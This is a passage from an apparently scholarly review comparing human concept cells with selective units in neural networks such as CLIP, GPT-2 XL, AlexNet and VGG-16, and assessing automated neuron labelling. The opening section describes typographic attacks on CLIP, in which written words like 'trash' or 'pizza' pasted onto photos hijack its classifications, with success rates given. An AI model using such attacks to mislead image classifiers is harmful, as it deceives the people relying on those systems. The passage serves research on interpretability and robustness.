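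To measure how often such attacks work, Goh's team had a program write a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Writing "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as a waste container, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. Writing "shark" made it classify 62.2% as a great white shark, and "meow" made it classify 46.5% as a Siamese cat. In one example, CLIP's best guess for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the program added the word "pizza", CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

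The team worked out some of the attacks from individual units. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, so they predicted that writing "$$$" on a picture would make CLIP see a piggy bank. The attack worked on 36.4% of the photographs. This is good evidence for the label "finance", because the label led to a correct prediction about images that nobody had used to choose it. But the team found other attacks, including "iPod" and "pizza", by trying short category names, without looking at any unit.

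CLIP's ability to read text in images comes from its training on captions. The caption of a photograph of a shop front often includes the name on the sign, so a network that can read the sign will match the two more easily. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes the ability to captions that repeat words visible in the image. It examined LAION-2B, a dataset whose makers had used CLIP to filter the images, so such captions may be more common there than on the internet as a whole.

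Given the attack, a unit's response to a name still supports the response claim but gives little support to the computation claim. The word "spider" looks nothing like the superhero, just as Halle Berry's name looks nothing like her face, but CLIP's training rewards the model for treating the word and the superhero alike because both help it match images to the same captions. Goh's team describes CLIP's abstract units as a natural result of aligning images with text.

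CLIP's reading also depends partly on spelling. When the team compared its responses to images of single words, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis" and "Pairs", and those of "xbox" included "Lightbox". Misleading words also trouble people, who in the Stroop test are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word for a different colour. CLIP cannot take more time, and its error rate on the same task was very high.

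### Labels for units in language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit gives a separate output for every token. The simplest way to name a unit is the same as for images. Researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that give the unit its highest output, and look for what those passages have in common. This takes a person several minutes per unit, and even models from 2019 have hundreds of thousands of units.

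Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the procedure. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given unit most, along with the unit's output for each token. From these, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the unit. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only that description to predict the unit's output for each token of some test passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real outputs, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

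OpenAI's post of the same title reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 units had one that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the units in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote.

A high score also doesn't establish what the unit does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that is active on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter or counting sentences. The description "full stops" fits both. The team devised a stricter test, in which they replaced a unit's real output with the predicted one and measured how much the model's own predictions changed, but it required too much computation to use on most units.

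### Checking the labels

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had shown that the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can easily mislead. They studied BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values for number 221 all asked about the meaning of a song. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. A researcher who saw only one of these collections would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

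The team then asked two annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether these were top sentences or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. Across the four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

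BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences about songs lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and to have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. For these reasons, a shared theme among the sentences that activate a unit most is weak evidence that the unit stands for that theme.

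This result does not transfer directly to CLIP. BERT's 768 numbers are not outputs of a function like the rectifier, and Goh's team found single CLIP units easier to interpret than random directions. But that was their qualitative impression, and the share of CLIP units they judged interpretable, 76%, is no higher than the share of random BERT directions in which annotators saw a pattern.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's labels directly. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels. For each unit, they wrote sentences containing things the label covers and collected sentences that excited the unit. When a label predicted a response, the unit responded 64% of the time. The labels covered only half of the words and phrases that excited the units.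 One unit labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang's team uses an example to show how a label can score over 0.8 and still fail like this. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. The scoring set has five passages that strongly activate the unit, all containing "2000", and five random ones. The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 1% of all passages do, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, and the label can get a perfect score the other 95% of the time. Among the 300 labels, the original score had almost no relation to how well the label did in the new test.

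Huang's team counted any output above zero as a response. If a unit responds strongly to years and weakly to many other things, the label "years" would therefore score badly, even if it described the strong responses well. The labels can also be vague. More than 30% of them contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers tomatoes.

The team also checked whether the labelled units affect the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2000 is" correctly. If a group of units carries the year, copying their values from this sentence into the model as it processes "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer 2001. On most such tasks, units chosen by their labels had no more effect than units chosen at random. Units chosen by directly measuring which ones responded to the relevant words did much better, so the poor results came from the labels.

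### Automated labelling in 2025 and 2026

Much of this work has since moved from units to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label these features in much the same way, and sometimes still call them neurons. The labelling prompt in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) shows a model up to five top examples of a feature and asks it to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...", with the instruction "be specific; no hedging". A prompt like that will produce a specific label even for a feature with no clear theme, though the pipeline then checks the label on new examples.

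Other researchers have tried to make checking part of labelling. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring the possibility that a unit has no well-defined function. It proposes making new inputs from the suggested concept and testing whether the unit responds to them. *LINE* (2026) uses a similar method for image networks, in which a language model suggests concepts, an image generator draws them, and the unit's responses guide the next suggestions. This loop is closer to the two-session procedure that Quian Quiroga's team used with patients. LINE beat earlier methods on a benchmark for labelling units.

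Label scores remain hard to interpret. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most studies in which people rate labels check them only against a unit's strongest responses. *DUNE* (2026) describes a unit in a small Google model whose label scored 0.93, although the unit responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalyzed OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL units and found that GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the units' real outputs. OpenAI's files begin with the five passages that activate each unit most. A rule that predicts activity in the first five passages and none in the rest scores 0.227 without using any label. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which gives it an advantage, but it shows that part of a score can come from how the test is designed.

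Chen found a similar shortcut in a newer test, in which a language model reads a label and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Neuronpedia, a public directory of labels, stores many of these tests. In 91.3% of the passages that activate a feature, the word that activates it most strongly is exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under a more cautious assumption, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880.

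The labels still carry some information about when a feature is active, but they leave most of its behaviour unexplained. When Chen cut passages at random places, which removes the shortcut, one model's predictions correlated with the real outputs at 0.331 when the model was given the correct labels, and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled.

A label can also be right in one language and wrong in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features of Google's Gemma 3 that had topic labels and responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, though selecting them for responding to English and Russian probably inflated that gap. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters without changing the wording. The features missed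 it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters, which the selection cannot explain.

CLIP's units have a similar limit. One that Goh's team named "positivity" responds to images of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". But the team found no unit that responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script, which the name "positivity" does not suggest.

Neuroscientists have begun to borrow automated labelling. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses it to describe cells in the monkey visual system. It argues that earlier studies may have made single cells look less interpretable than they are, because the hundreds or thousands of images shown to each cell did not include the one that would excite it most.

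## What selectivity tests show about grandmother cells

The cells in patients and the units in CLIP became known for responding to few things. The extreme case is the grandmother cell, which responds to one familiar thing and nothing else. Neuroscientists have argued about such cells for more than fifty years, largely without a decisive test, because a patient can look at only a limited number of pictures. Researchers can test every unit in a network on every picture they have, but whether a unit counts as a grandmother cell still depends on how they measure selectivity.

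### From Konorski to Quian Quiroga

In the 1960s, Konorski arrived at his gnostic units by extending a pattern that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual system of cats. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a line at a particular angle, and cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complex shapes. Konorski supposed that the sequence continues until single cells respond to a whole face or a small object. Physiologists later found cells in monkeys that respond to faces, but each responds to many faces. As Barwich recounts, Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979 that they doubted there was a cell for any one item, though they had "no good alternative to offer". Barlow, who in 1972 had assigned each percept to a few cells, was later more confident. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes his claim that grandmother cells "can now be recorded from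 and studied reliably".

The version of the grandmother cell hypothesis worth testing is that many cells respond only to Halle Berry. Nobody in this debate seriously proposed a single cell per person. Even Lettvin's fictional surgeon had to remove several thousand cells to erase the patient's concept of his mother. If only one of the billion or so cells in the medial temporal lobe responded to Halle Berry, a study that recorded about a thousand signals would have had roughly one chance in a million of finding it. In 2008 Quian Quiroga and three colleagues rejected the many-cell version as well. They estimated that a familiar thing activates about two in every thousand cells in the region, or around two million, and that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 things.

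### Responding to a thing and standing for it

A year later the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother cells. He argued that highly selective cells fit the localist models that psychologists use to explain reading and object recognition, and that the important question is what a neuron "codes for", not everything it responds to.

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that recordings cannot answer that question. They used a model of reading that McClelland helped build in 1981, which has one unit for each word in its vocabulary. Like the "dog" unit that also responds to "log", its units become partly active for similar words. Each still codes for one word in the sense that its connections hold the model's knowledge of that word. Without the unit for "time", the model would no longer treat "time" as a word. But a recording measures activity,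 which does not show where knowledge lies. Most localist theories also assume several copies of each unit. Localist and distributed theories therefore both predict that one thing activates several neurons and that one neuron responds, at least weakly, to several things.

Plaut and McClelland's other objection was that Bowers had not explained what counts as one thing. They asked whether anyone has a cell for the piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning in February 2009. Bowers had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognized it through his experience with other toast. A cell for toast in general would solve this problem, but it would ignore differences that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread. Cells for narrower classes would still ignore finer differences. And if every remembered piece of toast had its own cell, recognizing a new piece would draw on many cells, so the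 scheme would no longer be localist.

In a blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers answers that the theory only ever covered familiar things. McClelland needs a cell for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and the vividness of this particular one may come from all the other cells active at lower levels of the visual system. This deals with the objection that the brain has too few cells, but it concedes that what a person sees when looking at one tulip depends on a pattern across many cells. The remaining disagreement is about how the person recognizes it as a tulip. In a comment on the post, Max Coltheart objected to Bowers calling a familiar person a "category", because your grandmother is a single thing, not a class of things.

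Bowers, Martin and Gale argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019) that the main evidence against grandmother cells comes from studies that found no cells selective for unfamiliar things. The best-known example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who showed monkeys the faces of unfamiliar people. Chang and Tsao found that each cell responded to one dimension along which faces vary, and that the combined responses of about 200 cells were enough to identify a face. They took this as evidence against cells for individual faces. Bowers replies that no theory predicts that a monkey would have a cell for a human it does not know.

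He is right about that experiment, but the reply does not apply to concept cells, because researchers deliberately show patients familiar people and places when recording them. Concept cells also fit the grandmother cell hypothesis awkwardly because it concerns how people visually recognize things, and as Plaut and McClelland point out, cells in the hippocampus do not directly bear on that. The patient recordings can still test whether a cell that responds to a familiar person responds only to that person.

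### What a hundred pictures can rule out

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how hard that test is. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people, places and objects, and a cell responds to 40 of them, or 0.2%. Researchers show the patient pictures of 100 of them, picked at random. The chance that the cell responds to none is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The chance that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.002 × 0.998⁹⁹, or about 0.16, which leaves about 0.02 for two or more. The cell therefore usually looks unresponsive. When it does respond, it responds to a single picture about nine times out of ten, and the researchers see an apparent grandmother cell although 39 other things would also have made it fire.

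Suppose a brain region contains equal numbers of grandmother cells, which each respond to one thing in 20,000, and cells that each respond to 40. If a test shows pictures of 100 of those things, a grandmother cell has a 0.005 chance of responding to exactly one picture, while a cell that responds to 40 things has a chance of about 0.164. Among the cells that responded to exactly one picture, those that respond to 40 things would outnumber the grandmother cells by about 33 to 1. A response to one picture out of a hundred is therefore evidence that a cell responds to many things, because a cell that responds to only one would probably have stayed silent.

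After a cell of the first kind has responded to one picture, the researchers would have to show about 350 more for an even chance of a second response, and about 1,500 for a 95% chance. At the pace of an ordinary screening session, 1,500 pictures would take more than seven hours, and by then the wires may have shifted.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, ran this reasoning in reverse. They started from the responses in 34 sessions with 11 patients and worked out what share of all things a cell is likely to respond to, which they called its sparseness. Before looking at the data, they treated every sparseness from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell responds to s of the S pictures it is tested on, the probability of a sparseness a is then proportional to

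aˢ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ, with the second exponent read as S minus s.

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, the likelihood is highest when a, the fraction of pictures it responds to, is 1%. This is true whether the cell is a grandmother cell or responds to hundreds of things, so one cell's responses are weak evidence of how selective it is. The team instead used whole sessions, averaging 42 recorded signals and 88 pictures, and considered how many signals responded and how many pictures evoked a response.

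The estimated share of cells that respond to a given thing, called sparseness, depends on what counts as a response. With the 2005 study's strict criterion of five standard deviations above the baseline, the average estimate was 0.54% and the most likely value 0.23%. With a criterion of three standard deviations, they were 1.2% and 0.70%. Waydo's team concluded that sparseness most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, a typical thing activates about five million cells, and if an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. Zimmer (2009) reported in *Discover* a lower estimate from Quian Quiroga's group, with about 0.1% of the cells responding to any given image and each cell responding to a few dozen things.

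The calculation assumes that all the recorded cells are equally selective, and the data fit that assumption badly. At a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session should have produced about 16 responsive signals, each responding to 1.3 pictures. The real sessions produced about 8, which responded to 16 different pictures, so on average each responded to at least two. Probably many of the cells respond to almost nothing and the others to more than the average. When Waydo's team left out half of the unresponsive signals, the average estimate rose to 0.9%. Other biases raise the estimate. Most of the cells near an electrode never fire during a session, so they aren't counted, and the pictures show things that patients know well, which evoke more responses. The team therefore treats its estimate as an upper bound.

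Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate concerns distinct things. A cell that responds to only one thing has a sparseness of 0.2% only if there are 500 things it could respond to, and people know far more than that. Yet Waydo's team describes how the number could be that small. The cells might signal that something is recent or familiar, and the memory system might keep track of only a few hundred things at a time. Each cell would then respond to one or a few of them. The recordings cannot exclude this, but it would mean that a cell that seems to represent Jennifer Aniston instead represents someone the patient has recently had in mind.

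Another defence accepts the estimate but denies that it counts against localist coding. In 2017 Bowers and three colleagues tested a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. When they set the model so that it identified words correctly, each unit responded to about 50 words. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, presents this as a match with the patient data. Fifty out of 30,000 is 0.17%, close to the lower end of the range Waydo's team found.

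The match is in the number of responses, but the kind of response also matters. Plaut and McClelland call a neuron's responses multiplex if the things that evoke them seem unrelated. A word unit also responds, more weakly, to words that look like its main word. Some concept cells fit this pattern, such as one that fired for Oprah Winfrey and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. Others respond to things that look nothing alike, such as an airplane and the actor Leslie Nielsen. A localist theory can explain those responses only by adding associations from the patient's experience. Barwich objects more generally that showing grandmother cells are possible is not enough reason to accept them.

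### Fully selective units in small networks

The limit on pictures and the bias in choosing them don't apply to a network. In studies from 2014 and 2016, Bowers and colleagues examined every hidden unit (a unit between a network's input and its output) in recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as input and can therefore hold a list in memory. The networks had to recall a series of words in order, as people do in tests of short-term memory. Some units were fully selective for one letter or word, meaning that their output was higher for every input containing it than for any input without it. In one network with 200 hidden units, for example, unit 89 responded to the word "cot".

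These results were surprising because the networks were adapted from one whose makers believed that it held lists as overlapping distributed patterns. Bowers explains the selective units by what he and others call the superposition catastrophe. Suppose four units represent words by pairs. "Cat" turns on units 1 and 2, "dog" 3 and 4, "cow" 1 and 3, and "pig" 2 and 4. Each word on its own is easy to read. But a network that holds "cat" and "dog" together has all four units on, and so does a network that holds "cow" and "pig", so nothing in the activity shows which two words it is holding. If each word has its own unit, the problem disappears. (Interpretability researchers use "superposition" for something else, the storing of more features than a layer has units.)

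Several findings support the explanation that networks learn selective units because they have to hold several words at once. When Bowers's team trained the networks on one word at a time, no fully selective units appeared. When holding several words together became harder, the networks learned more selective units. The networks could also recall lists of new words only if they had learned localist units, which goes against the common view that distributed codes generalize better. Bowers suggests that some cells in the cortex are selective for the same reason, since people also have to hold several things in mind.

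Later work from Bowers's group shows that the need to hold several things at once cannot be the only reason networks learn localist units. The group trained a network with one hidden layer on one photograph at a time, to give the same output for different pictures of the same person. It learned 16 localist units among its 500 hidden units. Another network of this type, trained to match random patterns with other random patterns, learned none. The group did not know whether the difference came from the images themselves or from matching many inputs to one output.

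### Five measures and a butterfly

The networks that recalled words were small. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin, Bowers and colleagues (2020) looked for selective units in larger convolutional networks (CNNs), mainly AlexNet, which learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and recorded how over 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. Other researchers had reported "object detectors" in such networks but had used different measures of selectivity, so Gale's team applied these measures to the same units.

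One of these units, number 1199 in the layer called fc6, responds to photographs of monarch butterflies. The table gives its scores.

| Measure | Definition | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the category gives a higher output than every other image | Fails |
| Precision | Share of the 60 images with the highest output that come from one category | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity | (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the average output for the category and b the average for all other images | 0.92 |
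| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the category's images that give a higher output than every image outside it | 0.08 or less |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-positive rate, at the threshold where the difference is largest | 0.82 |

Researchers who had used precision counted any unit with a score above 0.75 as an object detector. By that rule, unit 1199 detects monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images show them. But the collection contains 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 include only about 5% of them. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 of them give an output of exactly 0.

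Comparing averages also hides how much of the unit's output comes from other images. The average output for butterflies is 39.2, so a score of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other images. That average is low because most of the other images give 0, but there are more than 700,000 of them, so butterflies account for only about 4% of the unit's total output across the collection. A moderate output from this unit would therefore give a later layer little evidence that the image shows a butterfly.

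A maximum informedness of 0.82 looks high, even though the measure accounts for both misses and false positives. A threshold that lets through 90% of the butterflies and 8% of all other images would give this score. It would let through about 1,100 butterflies and 58,000 other images, so 98% of the images above the threshold would not be butterflies. Gale's team reports over 99% for unit 1199 and at least 96% for every unit it examined. Much of this is because butterflies are only one category in a thousand, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false positives than hits. The percentage is therefore a fair measure of how reliably an output above the threshold indicates a butterfly, but it understates how well the unit separates butterflies from other things.

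No hidden unit in AlexNet passed the localist test. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit that responds to monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors. They grant that there is no fixed threshold for calling a unit an object detector, and that a unit like 1199 responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other categories.

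The Jennifer Aniston cell fits the localist definition better than any of these units, since every picture of Aniston alone evoked more spikes than every other picture. But the cell was tested against only 80 other pictures, whereas an AlexNet unit was tested against about 720,000, any one of which could have lowered its score. Unit 1199 had an output of 0 for about 83% of all the photographs. In a session with 80 random photographs of other things, it would have given no response to about 66 and would have looked far more selective. Researchers can compare a cell and a unit on these measures only if they show both the same number of pictures, with the same share showing the preferred thing.

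The share of Trump-related images among those that most strongly activate CLIP's Donald Trump unit is also a precision score. Gale's results show that a unit can have a precision near 1 even if it responds weakly or not at all to most examples of its category.

Gale's team also tested whether people's impressions agree with the measures. Volunteers looked at images that a program had synthesized to excite a unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object. For one of these units, every volunteer saw a common object, which the team summed up as "dogs". The photograph that excited this unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its average output was highest for the category "monitor". Goh's team judged most of the CLIP units it sampled interpretable,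 but it studied a different network and accepted any theme. Gale's volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

A newer method, Network Dissection, compares where in a picture a unit is active with where people have marked an object. It labels the unit a detector for that object if the overlap is more than 4% of the combined area. Gale and colleagues looked at the units with the highest scores for "bus" in three networks. One unit, in GoogLeNet, had a precision of 0 for buses.

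The absence of localist units in AlexNet fits Bowers's explanation, since AlexNet classifies one image at a time and never has to represent two at once. The absence may also be due to AlexNet's size, because the recurrent networks were much smaller. Gale's team mentions reports of highly selective units in larger recurrent networks, and also in image generators, which do not face the superposition catastrophe. Nobody had yet applied the same measures to those units.

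### Selectivity from many inputs

In *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* (2020), the mathematicians Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov give a more general reason to expect selective cells. They argue that a neuron becomes selective simply because it has many inputs. Like a unit in an artificial network, their model neuron adds up weighted inputs and gives an output when the sum exceeds a threshold. Its weights start out random and shift towards any input that makes it fire, which neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. If the learning rate and the threshold are suitable, the weights end up proportional to one input.

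A neuron's response to other stimuli depends on how many inputs it has. If two lists of n random numbers between −1 and 1 are multiplied entry by entry and summed, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The sum is typically about 1/√n of the product of the two lists' vector lengths, which is 0.5 for four inputs and 0.1 for a hundred. So if a neuron has many inputs and its weights match one stimulus, almost any other stimulus gives it a sum near zero and it stays silent. In the simulations, the share of selective neurons rose from almost none to almost all as the number of inputs passed through a critical range of about 15 to 30. With 60 inputs, a large enough layer can tell apart more than ten billion stimuli, according to the calculation.

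A concept cell has to respond to different pictures of one person, so the model has a second layer, whose neurons learn to respond to groups of stimuli that arrive close together in time. Calvo Tapia and colleagues tested it on sound waves for eight musical notes, each in eight versions that started at different points in the wave. After training, about 85% of the first-layer neurons responded to one wave each, and every second-layer neuron responded to one note in all its versions. The network then followed a fragment of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy". The number of inputs a second-layer neuron needs grows with the cube of the number of stimuli it groups, so doubling the group takes about eight times as many inputs. The researchers suggest that a cell that groups too many stimuli starts to include wrong ones, and that the Jennifer Aniston cell, which also responded to Lisa Kudrow the next day,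 may be an example.

The title claims more than the model can support. The model shows that simple neurons can become selective through a simple rule, but the argument relies on stimuli that are independent of each other. Pictures of two blonde actresses have much more in common than two lists of random numbers. The model also fixes in advance how many stimuli a group contains. Having many inputs is not enough, since each unit in AlexNet's layer fc7 receives 4,096 inputs, far above the critical range, yet none is localist. AlexNet's training adjusts all the weights together to classify photographs and does not tune each unit to one image.

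### A search in a model of tables

Developers train foundation models on large amounts of data for use on many tasks. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for grandmother cells in one such model, TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of patients arriving at hospital emergency departments and had it predict four outcomes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts they tested were hospital diagnostic codes, such as the code for transport accidents.

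For each concept, they ranked all 2,304 units by how much information a unit's output gives about whether the concept applies. A unit's surprisal for the concept is the negative logarithm of the share of units that rank at least as high, so a unit ranked first has a surprisal of log 2,304, or 7.74. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. Selectivity is near 1 when the unit is highly informative about that concept and uninformative about the others, and low when it is highly informative about many concepts.

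The most selective unit that Knauer and Rodner report had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations in the intensive care task, with a surprisal of 6.13, which means it ranked fifth. In the task of predicting hospitalization, the most selective unit reached 0.62 for transport accidents. Both results were statistically significant, but those for the other two tasks were not. In one of these, a unit ranked first for its concept but had a selectivity of only 0.30, because it was also informative about other concepts. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some units are moderately selective, but they found no grandmother cells.

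Knauer and Rodner could examine every unit, but they point out that selectivity takes into account only the concepts tested, and that testing fewer concepts tends to give higher values. A unit with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations might respond just as strongly to something that no diagnostic code describes.

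## Direct comparisons of cells and units

Some researchers have tested cells and units on the same pictures to compare them fairly. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. The researchers ran the photographs through a face-recognition network and showed them to a monkey and to epilepsy patients with electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus.

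### The same faces for a network and a brain

The network, VGG-16, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. Wang's team called a unit identity-selective if its output varied more between people than the differences among photographs of the same person would explain. They counted an identity-selective unit as preferring a person if its average output for that person's photographs was at least two standard deviations above its average for all 50 people. Some units preferred one person (single-identity units) and others preferred several (multiple-identity units).

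A unit can pass the first test without representing a particular person. A high proportion of units in the earliest layers passed, although those layers detect only simple features in small patches of the image. The team suggests that contrast, wrinkles or make-up may be enough to tell some celebrities apart.

Of 667 cells recorded in the patients, 76 (11%) responded differently to different people. From the middle of VGG-16 onwards, the share of single-identity units was significantly larger than the share of single-identity cells in the patients. Wang's team attributes this to the network having only one task, whereas the medial temporal lobe has many. Noise in the cells' responses may also contribute. A unit gives the same output whenever it receives the same picture, but a cell's spike count varies between showings, and the patients saw each photograph only once. The same test can therefore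 detect smaller differences in units than in cells.

The team also trained a classifier to identify the celebrities from the activity of one group of units at a time. It succeeded with the selective units and failed with the unselective ones. This result was almost guaranteed for the original photographs, because the team had defined unselective units as those whose output did not differ between people. But the difference also held in a fairer test, with 50 celebrities the team had not used to choose the units. It held for cartoon versions of the faces too and, with lower accuracy, for upside-down faces. None of the groups of units distinguished well between kinds of object.

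### Comparing populations

To compare the network with the brain, Wang's team measured how differently each system responds to any two people. For each pair, they calculated the correlation r between the patterns of activity that the two people evoked across all the recorded cells, and used 1 − r as the distance between them. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs, so the cells gave 1,225 distances. The team calculated the same distances for each layer of the network and correlated them with the distances from the cells. This second correlation is high if people who evoke similar patterns in the cells also evoke similar patterns in the layer.

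In the monkey, the team recorded from 53 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, the last purely visual area. The distances there matched those in the middle to late layers of the network, starting about 50 milliseconds after a face appeared. In the patients, the distances matched those in the late layers, most strongly the output layer, starting at about 250 milliseconds. The order of the layers thus matches the order in which the two regions process a face. This is the study's best evidence that the similarity between the network and the brain goes beyond a few striking examples.

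The study provides less evidence about how close the match is. Wang's team plots the sizes of the correlations but bases its argument on their statistical significance. A correlation was significant if it was larger than at least 95% of those that the team obtained after shuffling the faces, so a significant correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence but may still be weak. The team warns against comparing the monkey's values with the patients', partly because the monkey saw each face about 56 times. The main analysis of the patients used only the faces of the ten people whom the cells most often preferred, which leaves 45 pairs of people, though the team reports a similar pattern for all 50 people.

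A match between populations does not match individual units to individual cells. Suppose a network has four units and knows four people, and each unit responds only to a different person. The first person evokes the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second evokes 0, 1, 0, 0. In another network, each unit responds to everyone except a different person, so the same two people evoke 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 1. In both networks the correlation between any two people's patterns is −1/3, so the distance between them, one minus the correlation, is 4/3. This measure cannot distinguish the two networks, although only the units in the first are as selective as grandmother cells.

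### Removing the selective units

Wang's team also removed units from VGG-16 by setting their outputs to zero, and tested how well the classifier could still name the celebrities. Removing 10% of the units at random from every convolutional layer did little harm. Removing 30% to 50% reduced accuracy in the later layers, and removing 70% or more made recognition impossible.

Removing all the single-identity units did about as much harm as removing 10% of all units at random. Removing all the multiple-identity units did less harm, and removing both groups did about as much as removing 30% at random. The team concludes that identity-selective units are critical for recognizing faces. Whether the experiment supports this depends on how many units each removal took out. If single-identity units make up about a tenth of the network, removing them did no more harm than removing the same number of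 units at random. Each group may also matter less than the conclusion implies, since removing either one alone did little harm.

The network also withstood the removal of 30% of the units in any single layer except the first. The team calls this plasticity, but redundancy is a better word, because they did not retrain the network afterward. Shuffling the trained weights also eventually abolished recognition. This shows that the network depends on its training, but not that it depends on any particular kind of unit.

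### Regions in a feature space

Several of the same researchers later used networks to work out what cells respond to. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), 15 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 kinds of object, such as dogs, mopeds and musical instruments. The team recorded 1,204 cells and analysed the 874 that fired often enough.

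1. Run the 500 pictures through ResNet, a network trained to recognize objects, and record the outputs of its last convolutional layer. This turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its features.
2. Place the pictures on a flat map so that pictures with similar features lie close together. The map uses no information from the patients. One direction on it runs roughly from artificial to natural objects.
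3. Mark each picture with the cell's firing rate when the patient saw it, and smooth the marks, so that every point on the map reflects the cell's response to the pictures around it.
4. Shuffle the firing rates among the pictures 1,000 times, repeat the smoothing each time, and keep the points where the real value is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones.
5. If these points form a large enough patch, more than 2.5% of the part of the map that contains pictures, call the patch the cell's tuning region.

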